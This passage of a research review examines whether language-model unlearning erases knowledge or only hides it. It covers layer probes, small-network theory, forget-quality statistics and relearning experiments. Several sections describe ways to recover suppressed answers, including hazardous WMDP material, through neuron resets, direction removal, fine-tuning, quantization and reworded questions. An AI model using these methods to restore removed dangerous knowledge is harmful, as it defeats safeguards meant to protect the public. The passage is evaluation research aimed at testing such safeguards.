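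They applied this to models unlearned on TOFU, MUSE news and the biology part of WMDP. The methods included NPO, SimNPO, gradient difference and RMU, but they did not test a KL term. One question from MUSE was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. The NPO model output 2004 and the SimNPO model output 2000, but the decoders at layer 28 produced 2005 for both. On MUSE, all the methods nearly eliminated word-for-word reproduction in the output, but the decoders recovered substantial parts of the articles from several layers. On WMDP, RMU leaked more than NPO and SimNPO, even though Li and colleagues had found little with linear probes.

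These results are suggestive, but the controls are weak. For Llama-2-7B, each decoder is a 32,000 by 4,096 matrix with about 131 million weights, and on the MUSE questions it was trained on 80 examples and tested on 20. On TOFU, a random split would put about 16 questions about each author in the decoder's training data, and these could reveal a lot about the other four. Reisizadeh and colleagues also don't report what the same decoders recover from a retrained model, so some of the apparent leakage may be recoverable from any competent model.

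They attribute the gap between layers and outputs to *decoder insensitivity*. Part of the last hidden vector may have no effect on the output, and decoder insensitivity extends this point to directions that have a small effect. Let $W$ be the matrix that turns the last hidden vector into logits, and let $v$ be a unit vector. The direction $v$ is $\varepsilon$-insensitive if every entry of $Wv$ is within $\varepsilon$ of some common value, so that moving the hidden vector along $v$ changes all the logits by almost the same amount.

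Their theorem puts this in terms of mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Let $S$ be the sensitive content, $h$ the hidden vector, $Z$ the output token and $C$ the prompt. Then

$$I(S;h)\ge\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N}{\tau^2}\right),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S),$$

where $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for a given $S$, $N$ measures its spread, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise along $v$. If $\mu_S$ is normally distributed with variance 1, $\tau^2=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the hidden vector carries at least 2.3 nats about $S$ and the output at most 0.0001.

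The theorem is less informative than it looks. Its second part takes the prompt as given, and in an ordinary network the prompt completely determines the hidden vector. Given the prompt, the output therefore carries no further information about $S$ in any model, even one that answers every question correctly. The theorem also covers only the last layer, whereas the leakage in the experiments is mostly in earlier layers, and later layers can keep a fact from reaching the output by other means. The basic idea about insensitive directions is still sound.

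The proposed fix, PARS, trains the model against the decoders. It adds a third term to the usual forget and retain losses:

$$L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha L_{\text{retain}}-\frac{\beta}{|P|}\sum_{\ell\in P}L_{\text{probe}}^{(\ell)} .$$

The sum runs over a chosen set of layers $P$ (four in these experiments), and $L_{\text{probe}}^{(\ell)}$ is the loss of the best decoder for layer $\ell$. Because of the minus sign, training changes the model's hidden vectors to make even a well-trained decoder fail. On TOFU, the share of forget questions with a correct answer was 26.7% before unlearning, 18.6% after NPO and 13.0% after PARS, which adds its extra term to NPO. On MUSE questions, PARS lowered the score only slightly, from 41.3 with NPO to 40.1.

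PARS may have over-unlearned on TOFU. On a membership score where lower values mean that a text looks less familiar to the model, the original model got −1.8, the other methods between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues count this as better forgetting, but a model that had never seen the text would probably score far above −100.

### A signature of memorised text

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, were more careful about what their probe could learn. They first trained probes to distinguish a memorised text, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, from a reworded version that the model had not memorised. These probes were perfectly accurate on every model, but their accuracy was not evidence of memorisation because they could simply recognise the words.

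So they collected several such pairs, trained the probe on all but one, and tested it on the pair left out. To succeed, the probe has to detect something that memorised texts have in common. They then repeated the procedure with two reworded versions of each text, neither of them memorised, and subtracted the resulting accuracy from the first. The difference should reflect memorisation rather than wording. In the last layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, accuracy was 0.992 on the original pairs and 0.455 on the reworded pairs. Averaged over layers, the gap was 0.35 for Pythia-70M and 0.30 for Mistral-7B.

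Some of this gap has causes other than memorisation. A Pythia-70M with random weights, which can't have memorised anything, had an average gap of 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained model on the same texts. But in the last layer, the random model's gap was about −0.04 and the trained model's was 0.24, so readings from later layers are more trustworthy.

The main claim is that this signature survives five unlearning objectives: gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and training towards "I don't know". The evidence is limited. In a tiny transformer with one planted secret, the probe's accuracy stayed at 1.000 after all five, but Rupa and Andy acknowledge that a probe in a model with a single secret is bound to reach that score. They tested four of the five on Pythia-70M. The probe's accuracy in the last layer fell from 0.929 (13 of 14 correct) to 0.857 (12 of 14) after RMU and did not change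 after the other three.

RMU also barely reduced the model's ability to recite the texts, so there was little forgetting to test. Gradient ascent severely damaged the model, raising perplexity on other text from 191 to about 10,200. NPO is therefore the clearest case of a method that strongly suppressed the texts without destroying the model's other abilities, though perplexity on other text still rose to 491.

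Their best experiment uses KL divergence to make a model imitate a clean one. They trained a small transformer to complete nine prefixes with fixed secrets, alongside nine control prefixes. They then trained a teacher network on all 18 prefixes with a new random continuation each time, so it had no secret to memorise. They trained the first network to minimise its KL divergence from the teacher's predictions on the same kind of data. This setup is close to ideal under the view that matching outputs is enough, since the teacher never memorised the secrets and the training covers the forget prompts.

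The student's outputs changed as intended. Its lowest probability for any of the secrets fell from 0.98 to 0.00003, and its perplexity on other text was almost identical to the teacher's. The table shows how accurately a probe could tell a held-out memorised prefix from a control.

| Model | Embedding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before distillation | 0.656 | 0.739 | 0.883 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
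| After distillation | 0.656 | 0.733 | 0.867 | 0.922 | 0.917 |
| Clean teacher | 0.661 | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.589 | 0.533 |

The retrained-style baseline supports the claim that a remnant survives unlearning. The student behaved like the teacher, but its later layers still resembled those it had before unlearning. This student started from weights that already contained the secrets, whereas the bird-image students of Nielsen and colleagues started from random weights.

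The result has two limits. The probe detects that a prefix was once memorised, not what followed it, so the result doesn't show that anyone could recover a secret. The network also has a vocabulary of only 43 characters, while its size implies hidden vectors of 128 numbers. At least 86 directions in its last layer therefore have no direct effect on the output probabilities, and information there can survive any amount of imitation. A language model whose vocabulary is much larger than its hidden vectors has fewer such directions in its last layer, though not necessarily in earlier ones.

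It is also uncertain how far the signature applies to benchmarks such as TOFU, which use fine-tuning to teach a model invented facts. When Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M on a planted secret, the probe trained on naturally memorised text performed no better than chance on it in almost every layer.

### Below-chance accuracy

Rupa and Andy also propose an unlearning method, probe-geometry alignment. At each chosen layer it takes the probe's direction $w$ and penalises

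$$\big(w\cdot(h_{\text{memorised}}-h_{\text{control}})\big)^2,$$

so that the two kinds of text look alike along that one direction and can differ in all others. This reduced recitation at a lower cost to other text than penalising the whole difference.

A new probe trained on the last layer of the aligned Pythia-70M had zero accuracy on held-out texts. A probe with no information would be right about half the time, but this one was always wrong, so reversing its answers makes them all correct. An auditor would therefore be mistaken to take the zero as complete erasure. In the small transformer, reversing the answers likewise raised accuracy from 0.189 to 0.811.

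Rupa and Andy recommend reporting the larger of a probe's accuracy and one minus its accuracy. This correction also raises the score of a probe that is only guessing. In their simulations, an uninformative probe averaged 0.656 after the correction with seven pairs of texts, and 0.572 with 30. A corrected score should therefore be compared with scores from shuffled labels, not with 0.5.

### How a small network hides a feature

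*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies why training would hide a feature instead of erasing it, using networks small enough to trace every step. Each network compresses 16 input features into four hidden numbers and then reconstructs them, so the features have to share those numbers. In the main experiment, two features, A and B, lie in exactly opposite directions. The researchers then trained the network to stop reconstructing B, using a squared-error loss and no KL term.

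Deleting B's direction from the hidden vector also deletes A's, and the error on A rose from 0.020 to 0.046. Suppressing B at the output left the error on A unchanged. For less extreme overlap, a linear edit can remove B and preserve A exactly, but it has to stretch some other direction by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features. This is 2.3 at a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. Entanglement therefore makes true removal expensive and hiding cheap, at least for linear edits.

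The output for B is $\max(0,\,s+b)$, where $s$ is a score that rises with B and $b$ is a bias. Training made $b$ so negative that the output was almost always zero, but $s$ still rose with B. Restoring the single saved value of $b$ raised the AUC, the chance that an input with B outranks one without it, from 0.505 to 0.815. A larger output does not by itself show that knowledge has been recovered. Removing the minus sign from the suppressed score also made the output larger, but the AUC fell to 0.159 because the network now responded more strongly to inputs without B than to inputs with B.

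In those runs the first layer was frozen, which guaranteed that the hidden vectors would keep B. When the researchers let that layer train as fast as the rest, the length of B's direction shrank from 0.2 to 0.002, restoring the bias no longer helped, and the AUC of a linear probe fell from 0.87 to 0.51. A more flexible probe built from decision trees still reached 0.72, so some signal remained, but it was weak enough that adding a little noise to the hidden vectors reduced this AUC to 0.50 as well.

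Surprisingly, the loss on B's own output did not cause most of this shrinkage. Training only the other 15 outputs shrank B's direction just as much, as long as B still appeared in the inputs. Samanta and colleagues explain this with a formula for the retained loss. If B is independent of the other features and its contribution to the hidden vector is $v$, the loss rises by

$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\,v^{\top}Hv,$$

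where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B, $n$ is the number of outputs, and $H$ measures how strongly $v$ disturbs the retained outputs. The network can lower its error by shrinking $v$.

The 15 outputs had the true values as their targets, so interference from B was an error to remove. A KL penalty instead preserves the reference model's errors, including this interference. Using cross-entropy on retained text as the retain loss might therefore gradually remove forgotten features that a KL penalty would preserve. This is an inference from the formula, and none of the five studies tests it.

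Samanta and colleagues say their study doesn't establish that unlearning in large language models works the same way. Real concepts depend on one another, whereas the target in the study was a single known input. Restoring the bias also requires a saved copy of the earlier model, so it isn't a general attack.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

The hidden vectors can change in the trainable networks but not in the frozen ones. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how long that change takes in transformers. They used ordinary fine-tuning on a narrower range of text, with no unlearning objective and no KL term in the main experiments.

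Their models first learned an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several equivalent ways, for example six. Fine-tuning then used only three of the six, and the share of the deleted expansions in generated sequences quickly fell from half to almost zero. However, the hidden vectors for a deleted expansion stayed nearly identical to those for its permitted equivalents, and began to diverge only after orders of magnitude more training.

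Suppression and the change in hidden vectors seem to have different causes. A consistent gradient moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\eta t$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ the number of steps. Random noise in the updates partly cancels out, so it moves them by about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time a gradient-driven change takes and quadruple the time for a noise-driven one. In the experiments, suppression followed the gradient-driven scaling, and the change in hidden vectors followed the noise-driven scaling. The old rules seem to have been lost more through random drift than through erasure by the gradient.

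Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented this loss without changing the initial suppression. To second order, a KL penalty pulls the weights in a similar way, but only in directions that affect the model's predictions on retained text. It might therefore help preserve forgotten material that depends on the same directions, though Luo and colleagues did not test this.

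Luo and colleagues are more confident than Samanta and colleagues that their finding extends to language models. A transformer trained on English and French, then fine-tuned on English alone, stopped producing French well before 100 steps, while its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about 100. They found a similar gap in Qwen2.5-Coder, an existing code model, only "in limited cases". Fine-tuning on entirely new rules produced a more complicated pattern of forgetting and relearning. They leave reinforcement learning to future work. Most unlearning runs are short, so if they follow the same pattern, they probably end after the behaviour has changed but before the representations have changed much.

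### Information that the model does not use

What the probe reads may not matter if the model never uses it, and Rupa and Andy's own results give this objection some support. They removed the probe's direction from one layer of Pythia-70M, and the gap in probe accuracy there fell from 0.64 to 0.16. The model still recited the memorised texts, with a drop of at most 0.12 nats per token. The information in that direction played almost no part in reciting the texts, so its survival after unlearning is poor evidence that the model could recite them again.

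The reply is persuasive for a hosted model. It is much less so for a model with public weights, because "never uses" describes only the current weights, and in Samanta and colleagues' networks, changing one number put hidden information back to use. Relearning tests are needed to find out whether an attacker without a saved copy can do the same to a language model. The signature that Rupa and Andy measure could also be harmful even if the model recites nothing, since someone with access to the weights may be able to use it to learn that a particular text was in the training data.

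A model can also use information that never appears in its output. In the grammar experiment, the models stopped producing the deleted expansions, but for a long time they could still interpret them when they appeared earlier in a sequence and use them to predict what came next. The bilingual model went on using French context for a while after it had stopped writing French. A probe would find the old knowledge in both models, and erasing it would make them worse at using this context to predict text.

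## How well tests of forgetting detect recoverable knowledge

Most claims that a model has forgotten something rest on its outputs. A correct answer that the model could not have guessed shows that it still has the knowledge, but a wrong answer does not show that the knowledge is gone, because a different question might still elicit it.

### Direct questions

In WMDP, the model picks one of four letters, and unlearning counts as successful if accuracy is near 25%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had undergone unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity material and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reports that some of the 23 models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter. But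 when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers, 14 of the 23 ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

That comparison needs care because a model gets some questions right by chance. Zephyr-7B answered 44% of questions correctly before unlearning. If it chose at random whenever it lacked the relevant knowledge, it had the knowledge to answer about 25% of the questions and got another 19% right by chance. An unlearned copy might keep choosing those chance answers for reasons unrelated to hazardous knowledge.

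Two interventions give firmer evidence that the answers remain in the models. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers rank first again. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction from the hidden states raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. The direction was the same for every question and can't contain the answers to hundreds of them, so the answers must already have been in the model.

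Direct questions also test only what the forget set covers. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) points out that other training data may contain similar information, so removing the influence of the forget set alone may not remove a fact.

### Statistical comparison with a retrained model

Forget quality is a p-value, so a high score means only that the test did not detect a difference from the retrained model. With few questions, the test can miss a large one. For two models with $n$ questions each and a largest gap of $k/n$ between their cumulative distributions, the p-value is

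$$p=2\sum_{j\ge1}(-1)^{j-1}\binom{2n}{n-jk}\Big/\binom{2n}{n},$$

where the sum stops once $jk$ exceeds $n$.

Suppose an unlearned model matches the retrained one on 36 of the 40 questions in TOFU's smallest task but remembers the other four answers perfectly, which puts their truth ratios below all of the retrained model's. The gap is 4/40 and the p-value is 0.99. With 12 remembered answers, the p-value is 0.054 and the model still passes at the usual threshold. It fails only at 13, with a p-value of 0.029. In the largest task, which has 400 questions, a model that remembers the same proportion of answers as in the first example, one tenth, fails with a p-value of 0.037.

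Forget quality depends heavily on the size of the forget set, which changes how some recent results should be read. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, August 2026) compared six methods on TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B. It describes only one of them, SPUL, as having a KL term on retained text. SPUL learns a soft prompt, a few vectors placed in front of every prompt, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

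SPUL's forget quality, which is a p-value, fell from 0.266 on 1% of the authors to 0.006 on 5% and 0.001 on 10%. If these values come from the standard test on all the questions, the largest gap between SPUL and the retrained model shrank over the same three tasks, from about 0.23 to 0.17 to 0.14. Forget quality fell anyway because the number of questions rose from 40 to 400, which made the test much more sensitive. Gupta and colleagues instead interpret the fall as a collapse with larger forget sets.

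SPUL still did worse than NPO, whose forget quality of 0.942 on the largest task corresponds to a gap of only about 0.04. SPUL's model utility was also low, at about 0.23, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 for the methods that change the weights. The study did not test SPUL without the KL term, so the soft prompt, the forget loss or the KL penalty may be responsible. Anyone with the weights could also get the original model back by leaving out the soft prompt.

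Small differences in forget quality, which is a p-value, mean little on the smallest task. NPO scored 0.919 and RMU 0.765, but the underlying gaps were 5/40 and 6/40, a difference of one question. Reporting the gap with a confidence interval would be more informative.

### Membership inference

Membership inference matters when someone wants to hide that their document was in the training data, but a text's familiarity to the model is a poor guide to the knowledge the model contains.

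In an extreme case from *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent at a high learning rate to carry out 100 successive deletion requests on the language model Yi-6B, then fine-tuned it again. The model then predicted only 2.1% of the forget set's tokens correctly, but the attack's AUC was 74.5%, above the original model's 70.8%, so the AUC did not reflect how little of the text the model could still predict.

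The opposite can happen too. After one request, ascent with a KL penalty lowered the AUC from 70.9% to 48.9%, about what guessing would give. The same model still predicted 71.0% of the forget set's tokens, compared with 78.9% before. (Some of that is ordinary skill with language, and without a retrained model nobody can say how much.)

The sign of PrivLeak can also change with the size of the forget set. In the TOFU comparison by Gupta and colleagues, RMU's score went from −29.9 on the smallest task to +15.2 on the largest.

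### Varied questioning

Singh and colleagues found that rewording a question can be enough to bring back a forgotten answer. Gupta and colleagues used strategic questioning, in which a second language model writes questions designed to draw out the forgotten answer and revises the ones that fail. They applied eight kinds of strategic questioning to each of the 40 questions in TOFU's smallest task. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and they counted any score above 0.2 as recovery.

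| Model | Forget quality | Responses with recovered information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

AltPO penalises the forgotten answers and trains the model towards plausible substitutes. The study's abstract gives a range of 72.8% to 84.3% for methods with forget quality above 0.91, but the 84.3% figure is for RMU, whose forget quality was 0.765. The range for the three methods above 0.91 is 72.8% to 75.3%. In November, Microsoft summarised the study in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) as evidence that a model can seem to forget knowledge without resisting its recovery.

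Some knowledge certainly survived, because one model unlearned with NPO repeated a 27-word answer about an author's parents word for word, which no model could have guessed. The percentages are much less certain, mainly because Gupta and colleagues tested the model from before unlearning on the strategic questions but did not test a retrained model as a control.

A retrained model would also get some answers right. The paper's main example of recovery is the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which is Kuwait City. Another question asks for the same author's gender. If the original model's recovery rate is $o$, the unlearned model's is $u$ and the retrained model's is $c$, a fairer measure of what survived is

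$$\frac{u-c}{o-c}.$$

For SimNPO, this comes to 83% if a retrained model would have scored 10%, and 53% if it would have scored 60%.

The automatic judge adds further uncertainty. One of the researchers, who could not see the judge's scores, checked ten responses and agreed with its verdict on seven. One disagreement arose because a correct disclosure scored 0.190, below the threshold. In a more worrying case, the judge gave 0.739 to a response that described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. A slightly higher threshold would not have prevented this error.

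Gupta and colleagues defend the judge by showing that its scores correlate strongly with word overlap ($r=0.924$). This is weak support, because an answer can have high word overlap without containing the fact. TOFU's answers repeat much of the question, and the wrong answer about the parents has 11 of the correct answer's 14 words. Retrying failed questions also creates more chances for the judge to give a false positive.

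Some evidence suggests that guessing is not the main explanation. If a handful of guessable questions accounted for the recoveries, the same questions should leak whichever method the developer used. But the leakage scores of different methods were at most weakly correlated, with coefficients from −0.02 to 0.29. Noise in the scores could also explain these low correlations.

Translating the questions into seven languages, with no other change, brought out far less, with 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) above a word-overlap threshold. All four methods had identical rates in six of the seven languages, so these figures probably reflect the questions and the measure more than what each model knew.

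The study excluded SPUL, which it describes as using a KL penalty, from the strategic test because SPUL's forget quality was too low. It therefore has no recovery rate for SPUL.

### Relearning

Early relearning tests often fine-tuned the unlearned model on the forget set itself, so the model could have learned the answers again. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tried to rule this out by fine-tuning on text that does not contain the answers.

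One experiment used gradient ascent to make the small model Phi-1.5 forget ten of the fictitious authors in the TOFU dataset. The model was then fine-tuned on questions about those authors that never mentioned a certain book, and tested on whether it could name the book. When asked about Al-Kuwaiti's books, the unlearned model invented the title "Tensor Law" before fine-tuning and gave the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan", afterwards. This attack succeeded more than 70% of the time when unlearning had been brief, and less often after longer unlearning.

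A second experiment used WMDP and five unlearning methods, including KL minimisation and SCRUB. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on general public information about the subjects of 15 questions, without the answers. A judge scored the models' answers from 1 to 10, and scores rose substantially under all five methods, from 1.27 to 6.2 for plain gradient ascent. A KL penalty did not prevent recovery, but the experiment was not designed to show whether it made recovery easier or harder. Part of the rise may be restored fluency, because the judge also scored the general quality of the answers and the unlearned models often wrote garbled text.

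The simplest experiment by Hu and colleagues is the most convincing. They trained Llama-2-7B to memorise sequences of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair. Next, they fine-tuned it on the same sequences cut off at "Anthony", so that "Mark" never followed. When the original sequences had contained the pair seven times, the model produced it again in every test after 17 steps. It did so in 23% of tests when the pair had appeared three times, and in none when it had appeared once. The model could not have learned the pair from the fine-tuning text, so the association must have survived unlearning.

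After unlearning with RMU, fine-tuning easily restored the model's multiple-choice accuracy but did not effectively restore its sentence completions, so a single relearning score can depend on the question format.

Deeb and Roger used a similar design later in 2024. According to 新智元, they fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the deleted facts, then tested them on other deleted facts that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

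### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues asked what distinguishes models that recover after unlearning from those that don't. Let $E_0$, $E_u$ and $E_r$ be a model's score before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. They call forgetting reversible if $E_u\ll E_r\approx E_0$ and irreversible if $E_u\approx E_r\ll E_0$. Irreversible forgetting is successful only if the drop in score is confined to the forget set.

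Their study tested both gradient ascent and NPO with and without the KL penalty. The table gives Yi-6B's token accuracy on the forget and retain sets after 100 successive requests. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Method | Learning rate | After unlearning | After relearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascent | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 9.1 / 6.2 | 80.0 / 65.0 |
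| Ascent + KL | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 9.1 / 6.2 | 81.1 / 64.8 |
| NPO | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 51.0 / 52.3 | 82.7 / 65.5 |
| NPO + KL | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 77.6 / 64.3 | 83.8 / 65.6 |
| Ascent | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.1 / 1.8 |
| Ascent + KL | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 9.0 / 6.2 | 1.7 / 1.6 |
| NPO | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 37.8 / 37.9 | 57.0 / 45.6 |
| NPO + KL | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 64.3 / 55.9 | 60.7 / 54.2 |

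After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the models trained at the two learning rates had almost the same accuracy, and both had probably collapsed into repeating some common token. Relearning restored one almost completely and left the other useless, so accuracy after unlearning did not indicate which model could recover.

At the lower learning rate, the KL penalty made no clear difference to recovery. It also failed to protect retained text from gradient ascent over so many requests. Combined with NPO, it protected retained text but also prevented most of the forgetting. None of the runs in the table meets the standard for successful irreversible forgetting, because every run in which the forget set stayed lost also lost much of the retained knowledge.

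To see what had changed inside the models, Xu and colleagues compared the hidden vectors at each layer before and after unlearning:

- **PCA similarity** is the cosine between the directions in which the two sets of vectors vary most.
- **PCA shift** is how far the average position along that direction has moved.
- **CKA** compares the similarities between all pairs of examples, as in the study of image classifiers by Yong and colleagues.
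- **Fisher information** is estimated here for each weight separately, from squared gradients.

In reversible cases, all four measures stayed near their original values or returned to them with relearning. In irreversible cases, they changed greatly across many layers and did not return. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding, which 新智元 describes, that models unlearned by gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO seem to compute the correct answer in their middle layers and suppress it shortly before the output.

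The measures are too coarse to locate a single fact. The direction of greatest variation probably reflects broad properties of the text, and a model could lose one author's birthplace without changing that direction. A value near 1 means that the general arrangement of the vectors survived, which is desirable on retained text even if unlearning worked perfectly.

### Telling recovery from fresh learning

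After a single unlearning request, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the whole forget set. A model retrained without the forget set would also improve if someone fine-tuned it on that text, so a return to the original score doesn't prove that any knowledge survived unlearning. The accuracies of 80% to 84% in the table even exceed the original model's 78.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have strengthened features of the forget set, but extra training on the same text is a simpler explanation.

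*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises this problem for fine-tuning and for some kinds of prompting, both of which can supply the model with new information. It recommends that a test add as little information as possible. There are a few ways to do this, or to correct for what the test adds:

- **Hold out facts.** Fine-tune on some forgotten facts and test on others that don't follow from them, as Deeb and Roger did. Tang and Khanna's test of CLReg was less strict, because the examples used for fine-tuning also counted towards the measured recovery.
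- **Give a retrained model the same fine-tuning.** If it rises from 5% to 20% on the held-out facts while the unlearned model rises from 5% to 60%, about 40 points of the second figure need an explanation other than fresh learning.
- **Fine-tune on unrelated text.** Xu and colleagues found that forget, retain and unrelated text restored the hidden vectors about equally well after repeated requests. Unrelated text can't teach the model the forget set.
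- **Change the weights without any data.** Quantization rounds the weights to fewer digits, and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, uses it because it introduces no additional target data. If forgotten answers return after rounding, they were still in the model.

A failure to recover the knowledge is harder to interpret. The fine-tuning may have been too short or used the wrong text, or unlearning may have damaged the model too badly for a short run to repair.

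Dorna and colleagues test the metrics themselves. They first check whether a metric separates models that learned the facts from models that never did, which they call faithfulness. Then they take models that appear to have forgotten the facts and check whether the metric's result holds after relearning or quantization. The second check is needed as well because a metric can perfectly separate models that know the facts from models that don't, and still miss a fact that unlearning has only hidden.

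*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) introduces the Unlearning Depth Score, which did best on both counts in a comparison of 20 metrics on 150 unlearned models. Activation patching copies hidden vectors from one run into another and measures the effect on the output. The score uses a retrained model to find the layers that hold the target knowledge, then estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of it the unlearned model has lost there. This looks more relevant than a probe because it measures information that can affect an answer, but it needs a retrained model, which a developer usually won't have.

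### Which tests bear on entanglement

Direct questions, forget quality and strategic questioning on the forget set test for residual knowledge, while membership inference tests for traces of the text. Neither these tests nor the Unlearning Depth Score measures how much the forgotten and retained material overlap.

A test can provide evidence of entanglement only if it includes retained material, preferably at different distances from the forget set. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compares changes inside the model on forgotten, adjacent and general content. It sorts 12 methods, tested across four language models, into four groups, from those that change almost nothing to those that damage the whole model. Overlapping representations would produce heavy damage to adjacent content and little to general content. This pattern doesn't prove overlap, because the unlearning method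 also affects the damage. Only experiments that vary the model's entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues did, can separate the two effects.

Relearning tests can provide evidence about both residual knowledge and entanglement if researchers vary the fine-tuning text. The inner-product formula for the damage from gradient ascent also works in reverse, so if retained and forgotten material rely on the same weights, retained text should restore the forgotten material faster than unrelated text does. In the experiment with first names by Hu and colleagues, the forgotten pair returned in all tests after fine-tuning on text that ended in "Anthony", in 20% after a list of women's names and in 9% after gibberish. The 9% suggests that almost any training weakens the suppression a little, and the rest of the recovery depends on how closely the text is related to what the model forgot. Xu and colleagues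 found hardly any difference between retained and unrelated text, so recovery in their models probably came more from undoing a general disruption than from shared weights.
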